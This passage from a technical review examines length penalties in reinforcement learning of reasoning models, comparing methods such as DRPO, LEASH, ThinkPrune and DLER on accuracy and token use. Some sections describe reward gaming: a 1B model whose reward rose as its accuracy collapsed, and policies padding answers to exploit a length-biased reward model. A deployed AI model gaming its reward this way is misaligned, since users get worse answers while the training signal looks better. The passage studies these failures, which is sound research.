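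GRPO removes some of this protection. In a group with no correct answers, the weight 1/G is the same for every rollout, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels both that weight and β. The shortest wrong answer then gets the same large advantage as under a flat penalty, unless training discards such groups.

The cancellation probably also explains how ALP works with a tiny penalty. Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with GRPO and a penalty strength β of 10⁻⁷, so a 10,000-token answer loses at most 0.001 of reward. After 100 training steps, the model used about half as many tokens with little loss of accuracy.

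After training, the model used about half as many tokens on every benchmark, including the competition problems. It spent 5.35 times as many tokens on its hardest 30% of problems as on its easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times before training. The higher ratio mostly reflects deeper cuts on easy problems, although Xiang and colleagues describe it as reallocating saved tokens to difficult ones.

### Reweighting the correct answers

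Under all of these penalties, a correct answer can get a negative advantage. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, consider this the main reason that length penalties reduce accuracy. In their example, three of six rollouts are correct, with lengths of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. Under the correctness-gated formula they receive rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong answers receive 0. The mean reward is about 0.26, so the longest correct answer gets an advantage of −0.17, compared with +1 without the penalty.

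The example exaggerates the problem because its rewards correspond to a β of 1, whereas Arora and Zanette require β to be below 1 and tried values up to 0.4. At 0.4, the three answers would earn 0.89, 0.84 and 0.68, all well above the group's mean of 0.40. Their penalty can make a correct answer's advantage negative only if the share of correct answers exceeds 1 − β, so the problem is limited to prompts that the model already solves fairly often.

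A negative advantage is not an error in itself. Subtracting the group's mean does not change the average direction of the update, because raising the probability of some outputs always lowers that of others. A negative advantage may still do harm when the group is small, if the update also suppresses useful reasoning that happened to appear in a long answer.

DRPO, which stands for Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization, compares correct answers only with one another. Each correct answer gets the weight

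w = exp((1 − L/C)/λ)

divided by the average weight of the correct answers, where C is the maximum length. Training raises the likelihood of the correct answers in proportion to these weights and lowers that of the wrong answers regardless of length. The exponential has the same origin as the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Here the reward is brevity, and the reference distribution is the current policy's own correct answers.

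A smaller λ favors short answers more strongly. With C = 8,000 and λ = 0.5, the three correct answers in the example get weights of 1.21, 1.06 and 0.73. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15. The weights are never negative, but the longest answer can still lose probability to the shorter ones.

For a 7B model, DRPO reduced the average length on four mathematics benchmarks from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, with a 2.6% loss of accuracy. Arora and Zanette's penalty reduced it from 2,975 to 1,841, with a 7.1% loss. Each method's baseline was its own version without a length penalty, and the baselines used different algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reweighting. Even with long correct answers protected, shortening reduced accuracy on hard problems. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the smallest model lost enough accuracy at every λ to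 get a negative score on Li, Chen and colleagues' measure of efficiency. That measure counts a proportional loss of accuracy ten times as heavily as an equal proportional reduction in length.

### A hard cut-off

*ThinkPrune* (2025) uses a fixed token limit instead of a penalty term. It states the limit in the prompt and cuts off each output there before checking it, so an output that runs over the limit has no final answer and earns 0. A correct answer earns the same reward at any length within the limit, so training favours finishing within the limit but not shortening outputs further.

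Near the length limit, scoring an overlong output the same as a wrong answer favours guessing if a guess is more likely to be right than further work is to reach the right answer in time. A harsher score for running over makes guessing more attractive. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an overlong one. If continuing leads to the right answer in time with probability q, and otherwise runs over the limit, its average reward is 2q − 1, which is negative when q is below 0.5. A certain wrong answer therefore earns more on average than a 49% chance of a right one. Scoring an overlong output below a wrong answer makes sense only if an unfinished output is worse for the user than a wrong answer.

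### Length pressure without a length penalty

Outputs often grow during reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that part of this growth, which researchers often read as a sign that the model is learning to reason more deeply, comes from how GRPO averages its loss. GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts, which spreads each rollout's advantage across its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. GRPO therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones, where each token is penalised less, and shorter answers among the right ones, where each token gets a larger share of the positive advantage.

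The effect can be large because wrong answers tend to be long. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) measured a 1.5B reasoning model's outputs on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Its right answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong answers 11,519. At those lengths, each token of a wrong answer gets about a third of the penalty it would get if the answer were as short as a typical right one.

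Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which divides by a constant instead of the rollout's length and drops the division by the standard deviation. When they compared the two methods on a 1.5B model, outputs under plain GRPO kept getting longer even as the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter on the test benchmarks, with similar accuracy. They also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the PPO formula does not include it. Another common correction, which Nohara and colleagues use as a baseline, divides by the total number of tokens in the group so that every token has equal weight.

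Fatemi and colleagues agree that wrong answers push outputs longer but think the explanation is incomplete, because a longer output adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. They argue that when the advantage is negative, making the token that ends the output less likely reduces the loss, so the model becomes less likely to stop where the wrong answer stopped. This remains true after Liu, Chen and colleagues' correction. But making any other token in the wrong answer less likely also reduces the loss, so the argument does not establish the net effect on length.

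Fatemi and colleagues' explanation for PPO involves a setting that shrinks the final reward as it passes back to earlier tokens. At the usual value of 0.95, the reward mainly affects about the last 20 tokens. The average loss over T tokens is then roughly proportional to −R/T, where R is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one, so a longer wrong answer has a smaller loss. They trained a model on four problems that it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5, and its outputs grew as the loss fell. Under their formula, longer outputs would have a lower loss whatever made them longer, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that the loss caused the growth. The growth itself is stronger evidence, because every answer earned the same reward.

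*RL in Name Only* (2025) offers separate evidence that wrong answers affect output length. A simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on right and wrong answers than when trained on right answers alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that high accuracy pushes outputs to become shorter and low accuracy pushes them to become longer. It finds that the net effect is fairly small in GRPO, because positive and negative advantages roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole outputs rather than individual tokens.

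Outputs often grow longer under GRPO, but they can also shrink, and the reference (KL) penalty can contribute to this. When every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, the advantages are all zero and only the reference penalty is left. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on unsolvable problems, and its outputs collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that this happened because shorter outputs incur a smaller KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) also reports that outputs shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO, but explains that terse answers were enough to earn the reward for a correct result.

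Fatemi and colleagues used the implicit pressure deliberately. They gave two reasoning models a second phase of PPO training on only eight problems, which the models could solve at least some of the time. Without any length penalty, average length fell by 54% for the 1.5B model and 40% for the 7B model. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4% and from 71.6% to 72.1% respectively, but the gains came entirely from a set of science and engineering questions. Both models lost between 1 and 3 points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks.

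If outputs get shorter after training with a length penalty, the penalty may not be the cause. Arora and Zanette saw outputs shorten on two benchmarks even with no penalty (β = 0). They compared their β = 0.2 model with both that run and the original model, and found that the penalty itself saved 22% of the tokens on AIME and 77% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. A comparison with the original model alone cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the training.

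### Penalties that adapt during training

A fixed penalty is hard to set because the right strength depends on the prompt and on how far training has progressed. Some methods adjust the strength automatically. For example, the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a penalty by Su and Cardie whose strength changes with the model's accuracy during training.

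Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a lazy length penalty in *Shorten After You're Right* because they worry that penalising length too early stops the model from exploring longer solutions that it could learn from. The penalty starts only once training accuracy is improving steadily, and it applies only to correct answers that exceed the shortest correct length by more than a set tolerance. On logic problems, the average length over training fell by 40% and performance rose by 14 points. On mathematics, length fell by 33% with no loss of performance. Because these are averages over training, the shorter answers also saved compute during training itself. Unlike Arora and Zanette's formula, this penalty stops favouring shorter answers once they are within the tolerance.

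LASER-D, introduced in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gives a bonus to correct answers that stay within a target length, and adjusts the target to the problem's difficulty and the model's progress. With the settings that Li, Chen and colleagues list for it, a correct answer earns 1.5 within the target and 1 beyond it. Shortening correct answers to fit the target can therefore increase the total reward as long as fewer than a third of them become wrong. In the headline result, LASER-D raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 5.3 points and used 64% fewer tokens. A reward that allows a large loss of accuracy need not cause one if most of the removed text was redundant.

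LEASH adjusts the penalty strength to meet a target for average length. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, start with a constraint that the average length L should not exceed a target T. The standard way to enforce such a constraint is to subtract β · (L/T − 1) from the reward and to learn β, raising it while the average is above the target and lowering it when the average is below. This is a flat cost per token with a variable price. Used directly, it would pay a bonus for every token below the target, so LEASH charges only for the excess:

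r = ±1 − β · max(0, L/T − 1)

The task reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. LEASH subtracts the length penalty and clips the result to between −1 and 1. A wrong answer already has the minimum reward, so the penalty affects only right answers. However, LEASH updates the penalty weight β using the length of all answers, so long wrong answers raise β and increase the penalty on right ones.

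On a 1.5B model with a 4,000-token target, LEASH cut the average length on four mathematics benchmarks by 62.7% and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. With a constant β, length fell by 57.8% and accuracy by 1.6 points. Li, Ma and colleagues also tested a variant of LASER-D, which cut length by 53.2% and raised accuracy by 1.5 points, so LEASH's advantage over it is only in length.

The adaptive strength helped much less when the target was tight. On a 4B model with a target of 8,000 tokens, LEASH cut length by 38.4% and lost 5.5 points of accuracy, while the constant version cut it by 38.3% and lost 5.7. Part of the reason may be that LEASH divides by the standard deviation, adding only 10⁻⁸ to avoid division by zero, so β cancels as before in a group where every answer is correct. Only the target then affects the update, so learning β cannot fix a target that is too short for the problems.

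In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) train a 15B ServiceNow model of the same name with a length penalty that is smaller for correct answers to hard problems. They set a limit of 16,000 tokens and apply no penalty until an output enters a buffer zone just below it. Within the zone, the penalty grows linearly from 0 to 1. For correct answers, they multiply it by the prompt's solve rate, so a long correct answer to a problem that the model solves 10% of the time incurs a tenth of the usual penalty. They do not reduce the penalty for wrong answers or outputs that reach the limit.

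The researchers compared this with the same penalty without the discount, using the same starting model, data and algorithm:

| Benchmark | Fixed penalty | Difficulty-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 71.7%, 11,100 tokens | 78.3%, 11,300 tokens |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 68.9%, 4,500 tokens | 69.8%, 5,800 tokens |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.6%, 1,500 tokens | 77.3%, 1,900 tokens |
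| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.7%, 7,000 tokens | 70.8%, 7,400 tokens |

The discounted penalty gave higher accuracy than the fixed one on all four benchmarks, and outputs were still 30–50% shorter than the starting model's. On AIME, the fixed penalty left accuracy slightly below the starting model's 73.3%, while the discounted one raised it above that. Little else differed between the runs, so this is good evidence that the discount helps. The size of the benefit is less certain, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and Pardinas and colleagues trained each version only twice. But the results within AIME fit the purpose of the discount, since on the hardest problems the discounted version wrote longer answers and accuracy rose from 10% to 22%.

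These methods all either penalise length or leave it alone, but the one in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) can also reward it. For each prompt, the method sorts the rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. The reward then favours longer answers to that prompt if the longer half is more accurate, shorter answers if the shorter half is, and neither if they tie. The comparison is noisy, since a group of eight has only four rollouts in each half. It can also be misleading, because a model that is failing to solve a problem often keeps writing. The longer half may therefore be less accurate even on a problem that needs more reasoning.

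## Experiments on length and accuracy

The reward formula determines which trade-offs between accuracy and length increase the reward, but not which trade-offs a model can achieve. Measuring how much accuracy a model loses by being brief requires training runs that differ only in the penalty, and such runs are scarce. Many papers instead compare their final model with the starting model, or with other teams' released models, which may have been trained on different data.

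### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Nohara and colleagues came close to the ideal comparison. They trained three small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-1.5B), Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same mathematics problems, and also trained R1-1.5B on programming problems. For each model and task, all runs used the same data, number of steps and 16,000-token limit, with no reference penalty. The runs differed only in the method and strength of length control.

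On R1-1.5B they varied the strength of Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP and DRPO, and added two baselines without a length penalty. On the other models they used ALP and one baseline. Each setting produced one trained policy, which they tested on four mathematics benchmarks, sampling 16 or 64 answers to each problem. They tested the programming runs on HumanEval and MBPP+, two sets of short coding tasks.

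With R1-1.5B, accuracy on all four mathematics benchmarks rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell under all three penalties. Accuracy on the programming benchmarks also peaked and then declined. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best policy trained with ALP solved 24.7% of problems with about 6,600 tokens, while the policy trained without a penalty solved 19.5% with more than 12,000. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is about one and a half problems, and some of it could be luck in a single training run. But the same pattern appeared across methods and tasks, which is hard to attribute to luck.

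Qwen3-1.7B was a partial exception. Its accuracy peaked only mildly as the ALP penalty varied. The policy trained without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised one, so the penalty could save tokens but not improve accuracy.

The length at which accuracy peaks also depends on the problems. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four benchmarks, accuracy rose with length over nearly the whole range for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the 1.7B model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the 4B model. Nohara and colleagues think even the models' longest outputs were below the best length for such hard problems. A developer who chose the penalty strength for Qwen3-4B-Base using AIME 2024 would probably have lowered its accuracy on AIME 2025.

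The researchers tested two other explanations for the peak, both on R1-1.5B. The first was that policies with short outputs learned less because they see fewer tokens in training. The short-output runs still did worse when runs were compared after equal training time, which gave them more steps. The second was that policies with long outputs ran into the 32,000-token limit used in testing. Doubling the limit left the shape unchanged, and about as many outputs still failed to finish.

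Unstable training can also shorten outputs. In a preliminary run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with no length penalty, both output length and accuracy fell. That run made many updates from each batch of rollouts, and the problem went away when the researchers made only one update per batch. One of the ALP runs also failed the first time, and the researchers reported a second attempt with the same settings.

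### Mode accuracy and mode leakage

To find out why longer outputs can be less accurate, Nohara and colleagues sorted the sampled answers to each problem into groups. They grouped mathematics answers by final answer and programs by their outputs on a set of test inputs. The largest group is the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the mode is correct, and mode leakage is the average share of samples that fall outside the mode.

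Suppose a policy with short outputs has the right mode on 6 of 10 problems and never solves the other four. If 90% of its samples on every problem fall in the mode, its accuracy on a single attempt is 54%. A policy with longer outputs has the right mode on 7 problems and never solves the other three, but only 70% of its samples fall in the mode, so its single-attempt accuracy is 49%. The second policy has higher mode accuracy (70% rather than 60%), but its single-attempt accuracy is lower because its leakage is 30% rather than 10%.

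The trained policies followed this pattern. Mode accuracy kept rising with length even where ordinary accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. On Qwen3-4B-Base, leakage rose steadily with length. On the other two models, it was usually lowest near the most accurate policies and higher for both shorter and longer ones. The short policies gave varying answers across samples, and their modes were often wrong. The long policies' modes were more often right, but individual samples differed from the mode more often.

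The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. Mode accuracy is the accuracy of a majority vote over the samples, so someone who draws 64 answers and takes the most common one may do better with a policy that writes more than is best for a single attempt, though they would have to generate 64 long outputs. The decomposition attributes the loss to the spread of the answers but does not explain why more reasoning spreads them out.

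### Keeping only the short rollouts

Nohara and colleagues also tried Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), which has no length penalty. It samples a larger group of rollouts, discards some and trains on the rest. They used the simplest version, which samples 16 rollouts and keeps the 8 shortest. They could not reproduce the shortening that GFPO's developers had reported. On both models they tried, outputs grew during training and ended up longer than those from the baseline with no length control. The outputs had looked shorter at first only because the logging code averaged the lengths after the filter had removed the long ones.

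They hypothesize that the model never learns to avoid long wrong answers because the filter removes them from training. This fits the earlier evidence that wrong answers strongly affect length, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also discarded long wrong answers and still shortened responses. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, they trained the model to imitate only those rollouts that were correct and within a token limit. On R1-1.5B, this cut the average length from 10,178 tokens to 2,186.

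Imitation makes every kept rollout more likely, whereas GFPO computes advantages within the kept half, where they sum to zero, so its update does not favour the short half as a whole over the long half. This may explain why the filter alone did not shorten the outputs. Nohara and colleagues did not test GFPO's other version, which ranks rollouts by reward per token.

### A collapse that raised the reward

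*Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result in an appendix. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B using GRPO with a flat penalty of 0.005 per token and a reference penalty with a strength of 0.04. After 50 steps, the average output on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

With the accuracy and length of each checkpoint, we can calculate the average reward, leaving out the reference penalty:

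| Benchmark | Start | After 30 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9%, 78.4 tokens, reward 0.147 | 41.6%, 48.2 tokens, reward 0.175 | 35.6%, 29.4 tokens, reward 0.209 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3%, 97.3 tokens, reward −0.334 | 12.2%, 59.7 tokens, reward −0.177 | 8.1%, 39.5 tokens, reward −0.117 |
| SVAMP | 64.3%, 40.1 tokens, reward 0.443 | 60.7%, 25.7 tokens, reward 0.479 | 54.3%, 16.6 tokens, reward 0.460 |
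| MultiArith | 97.8%, 41.3 tokens, reward 0.772 | 92.2%, 27.7 tokens, reward 0.784 | 83.9%, 17.7 tokens, reward 0.751 |

On GSM8K, the reward rose from 0.147 to 0.209 while the model lost a third of its accuracy. Using 49 fewer tokens added 0.245 to the reward, and the 18.3-point drop in accuracy subtracted only 0.183. Training did raise the reward, but the formula penalized length too heavily relative to accuracy. The same change would have lowered the reward at any penalty strength below about 0.0037 per token.

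On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, even the starting model had a negative average reward, so an empty answer would have earned more than the average attempt. On MultiArith, where the model was almost always right to begin with, the reward ended below its starting value, so the shortening went too far even by the formula's own standard. Because a single policy handles every prompt, learning to give shorter answers to hard problems, where this raises the reward, can also shorten answers to easy ones.

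At a penalty of 0.005 per token, a 200-token output cancels the reward for a correct answer. Even at this rate, gating the penalty on correctness would have helped. If correct answers are about as long as the average output, the starting model would get a reward of 0.328 on GSM8K and the collapsed model 0.304, so collapsing would no longer increase the reward.

Xie and colleagues ran this experiment as a baseline for their own method, which replaces predictable stretches of reasoning with compact internal representations. Their method reduced the written reasoning by 58.4% and lost 2.8 points of accuracy, whereas the baseline's length penalty met its target but ruined the model. They report only one penalty strength for the baseline, and they trained their own method with a penalty that applied only to correct answers, so the comparison does not show what a well-chosen length penalty could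 have done.

Cuts of this size don't always reduce accuracy. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) tests a penalty proportional to length on Flawed Fictions, a yes-or-no task about stories. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the penalty cut the average output from about 115 tokens to 17, and accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 88.7% without the penalty. The omitted reasoning was evidently unnecessary for that task. The researchers expect the penalty to be harder to balance in long-form writing.

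### Hard problems lose the most

Milder penalties usually have little effect on average accuracy, but they can still cause a large loss on the hardest problems. In work at Amazon, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues compared several penalties on Qwen3-8B (*Correct, Concise and Complete*). They trained the model on mathematics problems and tested it on seven benchmarks, including science, programming and common-sense questions.

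| Training | Average tokens | Average accuracy | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8,298 | 69.9% | 93.6% | 68.5% |
| Cut-off at 16,000 tokens | 7,633 | 69.8% | 94.0% | 67.0% |
| Cut-off at 8,000 | 6,337 | 68.6% | 93.8% | 61.9% |
| Cut-off lowered from 8,000 to 4,000 | 5,434 | 66.9% | 93.4% | 55.5% |
| Penalty relative to the group's shortest and longest outputs | 4,583 | 64.8% | 92.2% | 50.2% |
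| Amazon's multi-stage method | 5,925 | 68.7% | 93.8% | 62.4% |

The researchers treat the 16,000-token cut-off as training without a length penalty, so it serves as a control. Accuracy under the harshest penalty was 1.8 points lower than the control's on MATH-500 and 16.8 points lower on AIME 2025. The averages also include benchmarks where length hardly matters, such as the common-sense questions, on which accuracy stayed within a point of the starting model's under every method in the table.

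Amazon's own method first fine-tunes the model on reasoning with the closing summary removed. It then applies a penalty equal to the share of reasoning tokens that come after the first correct answer. The model can therefore work towards an answer and correct earlier mistakes without being penalized. This targets redundant checking much more precisely than a penalty on the total token count. The trained model still scored 6.1 points lower on AIME 2025 than the starting model.

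One likely reason is that the penalty depends on information the model does not have. During training, a program has the correct answer and can mark everything the model writes after reaching it as unnecessary. Without that answer, the model can only learn to check less often, including when a check would have caught a mistake. After training, Rakotonirina and colleagues saw fewer checks that used a second method, and they suggest that this may affect performance.

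*ThinkPrune*, which gives no reward to outputs that exceed a token limit, also produced small average losses in accuracy. In its gradual version, the limit falls from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000.

| Model | Average tokens | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% | 29.4% → 27.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% | 40.3% → 36.5% |
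| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% | 78.8% → 72.5% |

R1-1.5B learned to reason by imitating a larger model and, unlike the other two models, had no reinforcement learning before this experiment. The researchers call it unsaturated, meaning that further training can still improve it. Its average accuracy rose slightly under the limit, but part of that rise may be the ordinary benefit of reinforcement learning, offsetting a loss of accuracy from the shorter outputs. The other two models had less left to gain from training, so this loss is easier to see in their results.

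Some of the loss comes from how the researchers chose which version of each model to keep. They took the version with the shortest outputs among those that kept at least 90% of the original accuracy on a separate set of AIME problems. QwQ-32B lost 8% of its original accuracy on AIME 2024, which is in line with that rule. During training, its outputs on AIME fell from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply when they became shorter. Lowering the token limit gradually helped DeepScaleR, which scored 63.2% on average, compared with 61.7% when training started at 2,000 tokens, but it did not help QwQ-32B.

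A penalty can also be heavier on some parts of an output than on others. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAP, which splits the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and, after each step, measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. If a correct output is longer than the median correct output in its group, SWAP penalizes the excess length and puts most of the penalty on the steps that raised this probability least. On R1-1.5B, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 47.7% to 53.4%, with 64.3% fewer tokens.

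They also trained versions of the model with parts of the method changed:

| Version | Average tokens | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9,775 | 83.4% | 26.7% | 23.5% |
| Step rewards, no length penalty | 5,726 | 85.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% |
| Same fixed penalty on every step | 2,250 | 83.7% | 25.2% | 20.6% |
| Charge for excess length, spread evenly | 4,676 | 86.4% | 32.9% | 25.4% |
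| SWAP | 3,486 | 86.5% | 33.9% | 23.3% |

The fixed penalty per step lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on MATH-500, 7.3 on AIME 2024 and 3.7 on AIME 2025, compared with the version without a length penalty. Average accuracy was still higher than the starting model's (49.1% against 47.7%), because the rest of the training more than made up for the loss.

The fixed penalty also produced by far the shortest outputs, so its loss of accuracy may come as much from the penalty's strength as from treating every step alike. The version that spreads the same kind of penalty evenly across steps is a fairer test of SWAP's main idea. SWAP and the even version both averaged 53.4% accuracy, and SWAP used a quarter fewer tokens. However, the even version scored 2.1 points higher on AIME 2025, where SWAP finished slightly below the starting model.

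Li, Li and colleagues varied the weight of the step-level term. Moderate weights shortened the outputs with little loss of accuracy, but above about 0.4, accuracy on the two AIME sets fell sharply. Raising the weight beyond 0.7 shortened the outputs only a little more. On AIME 2025, the average output fell from 1,455 tokens at a weight of 0.7 to 1,318 at 1.0.

Accuracy does not always drop most on the hardest problems. In the same experiments, a length penalty on the final reward alone lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 83.4% to 79.5%, while accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 29.8%.

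### Whether better optimisation removes the cost

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue instead that accuracy falls because of faults in the training algorithm, and that elaborate penalties are unnecessary. To show this, they used a crude penalty, a cut-off at 4,000 tokens, and changed the algorithm.

DLER identifies three faults. First, a tight cut-off gives many promising rollouts zero reward, which makes the rewards noisier. The average reward variance within a prompt was 0.4 with a 4,000-token limit and 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit. GRPO subtracts each group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a noisy estimate from only 16 rollouts, and this biases the advantages. DLER still subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. On AIME 2024, this change alone improved a 7B model's accuracy by about 3 points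 at roughly the same length.

The second fault comes from clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can raise a token's probability. The tokens that hit this limit tend to be rare. Only about 1% of tokens were affected, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. Blocking their updates makes the model's outputs less varied and leaves it fewer approaches to learn from, so DLER raises the upper limit.

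The third fault is a shortage of useful groups. Early in training, all 16 rollouts received no reward on about half of the prompts, mostly because they ran over the cut-off. Later, all 16 were correct on nearly 40% of prompts, mostly easy ones with short answers. DLER discards both kinds of group and samples new prompts until the batch is full. With this change, outputs shrank quickly at first, then grew to use more of the 4,000-token allowance. Without it, they stayed at around 2,000 tokens.

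The complete recipe worked well on two models that had learned to reason by imitation. On R1-1.5B, average length fell from 10,499 tokens to 2,466 and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. On the 7B model, length fell from 7,747 to 2,405 and AIME accuracy barely changed, from 55.4% to 55.6%. Accuracy improved on the other four benchmarks for both models. The researchers also tried more complicated penalties in the same recipe, which produced different balances of length and accuracy, but none was clearly better than the cut-off.

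Other experiments support part of the diagnosis. Zhao, Chen and colleagues also combined a plain cut-off with a simpler training objective. R1-1.5B then used 79% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%, though its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.0% to 23.3%. *GDPO* (2026) scales the accuracy and length rewards separately before combining them. Under both GDPO and plain GRPO, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps and its accuracy fell for a while, but accuracy recovered better under GDPO. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a learned tendency toward short or long outputs carries over to other subjects. They recommend raising the token limit if length falls too fast. In one of their runs, a Qwen3 model gained 2.1 points on AIME 2025 while its outputs became 14.5% shorter.

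Still, DLER's gains over the starting model, R1-1.5B, do not rule out that its tight length limit reduced accuracy. DeepScaleR-1.5B was trained from the same model with reinforcement learning but without such a tight limit. In the *ThinkPrune* experiments, it solves 40.3% of AIME 2024 with about 9,500 tokens per problem, compared with 34.4% and about 3,600 tokens for DLER's model. The two papers report almost the same AIME score for R1-1.5B itself, so the comparison is reasonable, though the training runs differed in more than the limit.

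DLER also reduced the accuracy of a stronger starting model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. With a 6,000-token limit, average length fell by 55% and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues blame the public training problems, which they consider too easy for such a model. They recovered the lost accuracy by keeping only the largest quarter of the changes to the model's parameters, scaling these down and adding them to the original model. The resulting model scored 66.7% on AIME, with average length 46% below the original. DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B also lost accuracy under a token limit, which suggests a simpler explanation, that when a model has little left to gain from training, nothing offsets the accuracy lost by shortening its outputs. Amazon's results fit this explanation only loosely. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B had also learned by imitation, and both lost some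 accuracy.

The experiments by Nohara and colleagues are a better test because their setup avoids most of the faults that DLER corrects. They made one update per batch, so clipping had little effect. They discarded groups that provided no training signal, and fewer than 10% of rollouts reached the token limit at the start of training. One of their methods, Arora and Zanette's, does not divide by the standard deviation. Strong penalties still produced policies less accurate than those with intermediate lengths. Poor optimisation can make shorter outputs lose more accuracy than necessary, but correcting it did not eliminate the loss.

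Penalty design also mattered, at least under ordinary GRPO. In Amazon's comparison on AIME 2024, the group-relative penalty gave 67.0% accuracy with 11,723 tokens, while the gradually lowered cut-off gave 71.2% with 9,114. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) attributes such results to mixing length and correctness in one reward, and *Overthinking Reduction with Decoupled Rewards and Curriculum Data Scheduling* attributes them to penalties on whole outputs, which suppress useful exploratory tokens. DRPO, which compares correct answers only with one another, cut length on GSM8K by 77% with a 1.1% loss of accuracy, while Li, Chen and colleagues report that the next-best method cut it by 68% with a 4.3% loss. These proposals all change both the reward and the update, so they do not separate the two explanations.

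DLER's diagnosis does not explain the Llama-3.2-1B collapse. The reward on GSM8K rose as accuracy fell, so an algorithm that maximised the same reward more effectively could have made the model worse.

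## Length penalties with learned preference rewards

In the mathematics experiments, the main purpose of a length penalty was to save tokens. When a preference reward model overvalues length, the penalty also corrects that error, so the shorter answers could be better too.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 to the score for every token, whatever the token contributes. A policy can then gain 0.4 by adding 200 tokens of padding. A penalty of 0.002 per token cancels that gain and leaves the rest of the score unchanged. A penalty of 0.004 overcorrects, because 200 extra tokens then lose a net 0.4 for their length, even if the reader needs them. Developers don't know the right value, because longer answers often contain more of what people asked for.

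### How much of the reward was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three tasks: long-form questions from the WebGPT dataset, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations from the RLCD dataset. They sorted outputs into 20-token bands and compared rewards within each band before and after training. Gains within a band owe almost nothing to length, and the rest of the total gain comes from moving to longer bands.

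| Task | Average tokens | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is rough because few WebGPT outputs from before and after training fell into the same length band. The share was 15.1% with a stronger reference penalty, which kept the lengths closer together.

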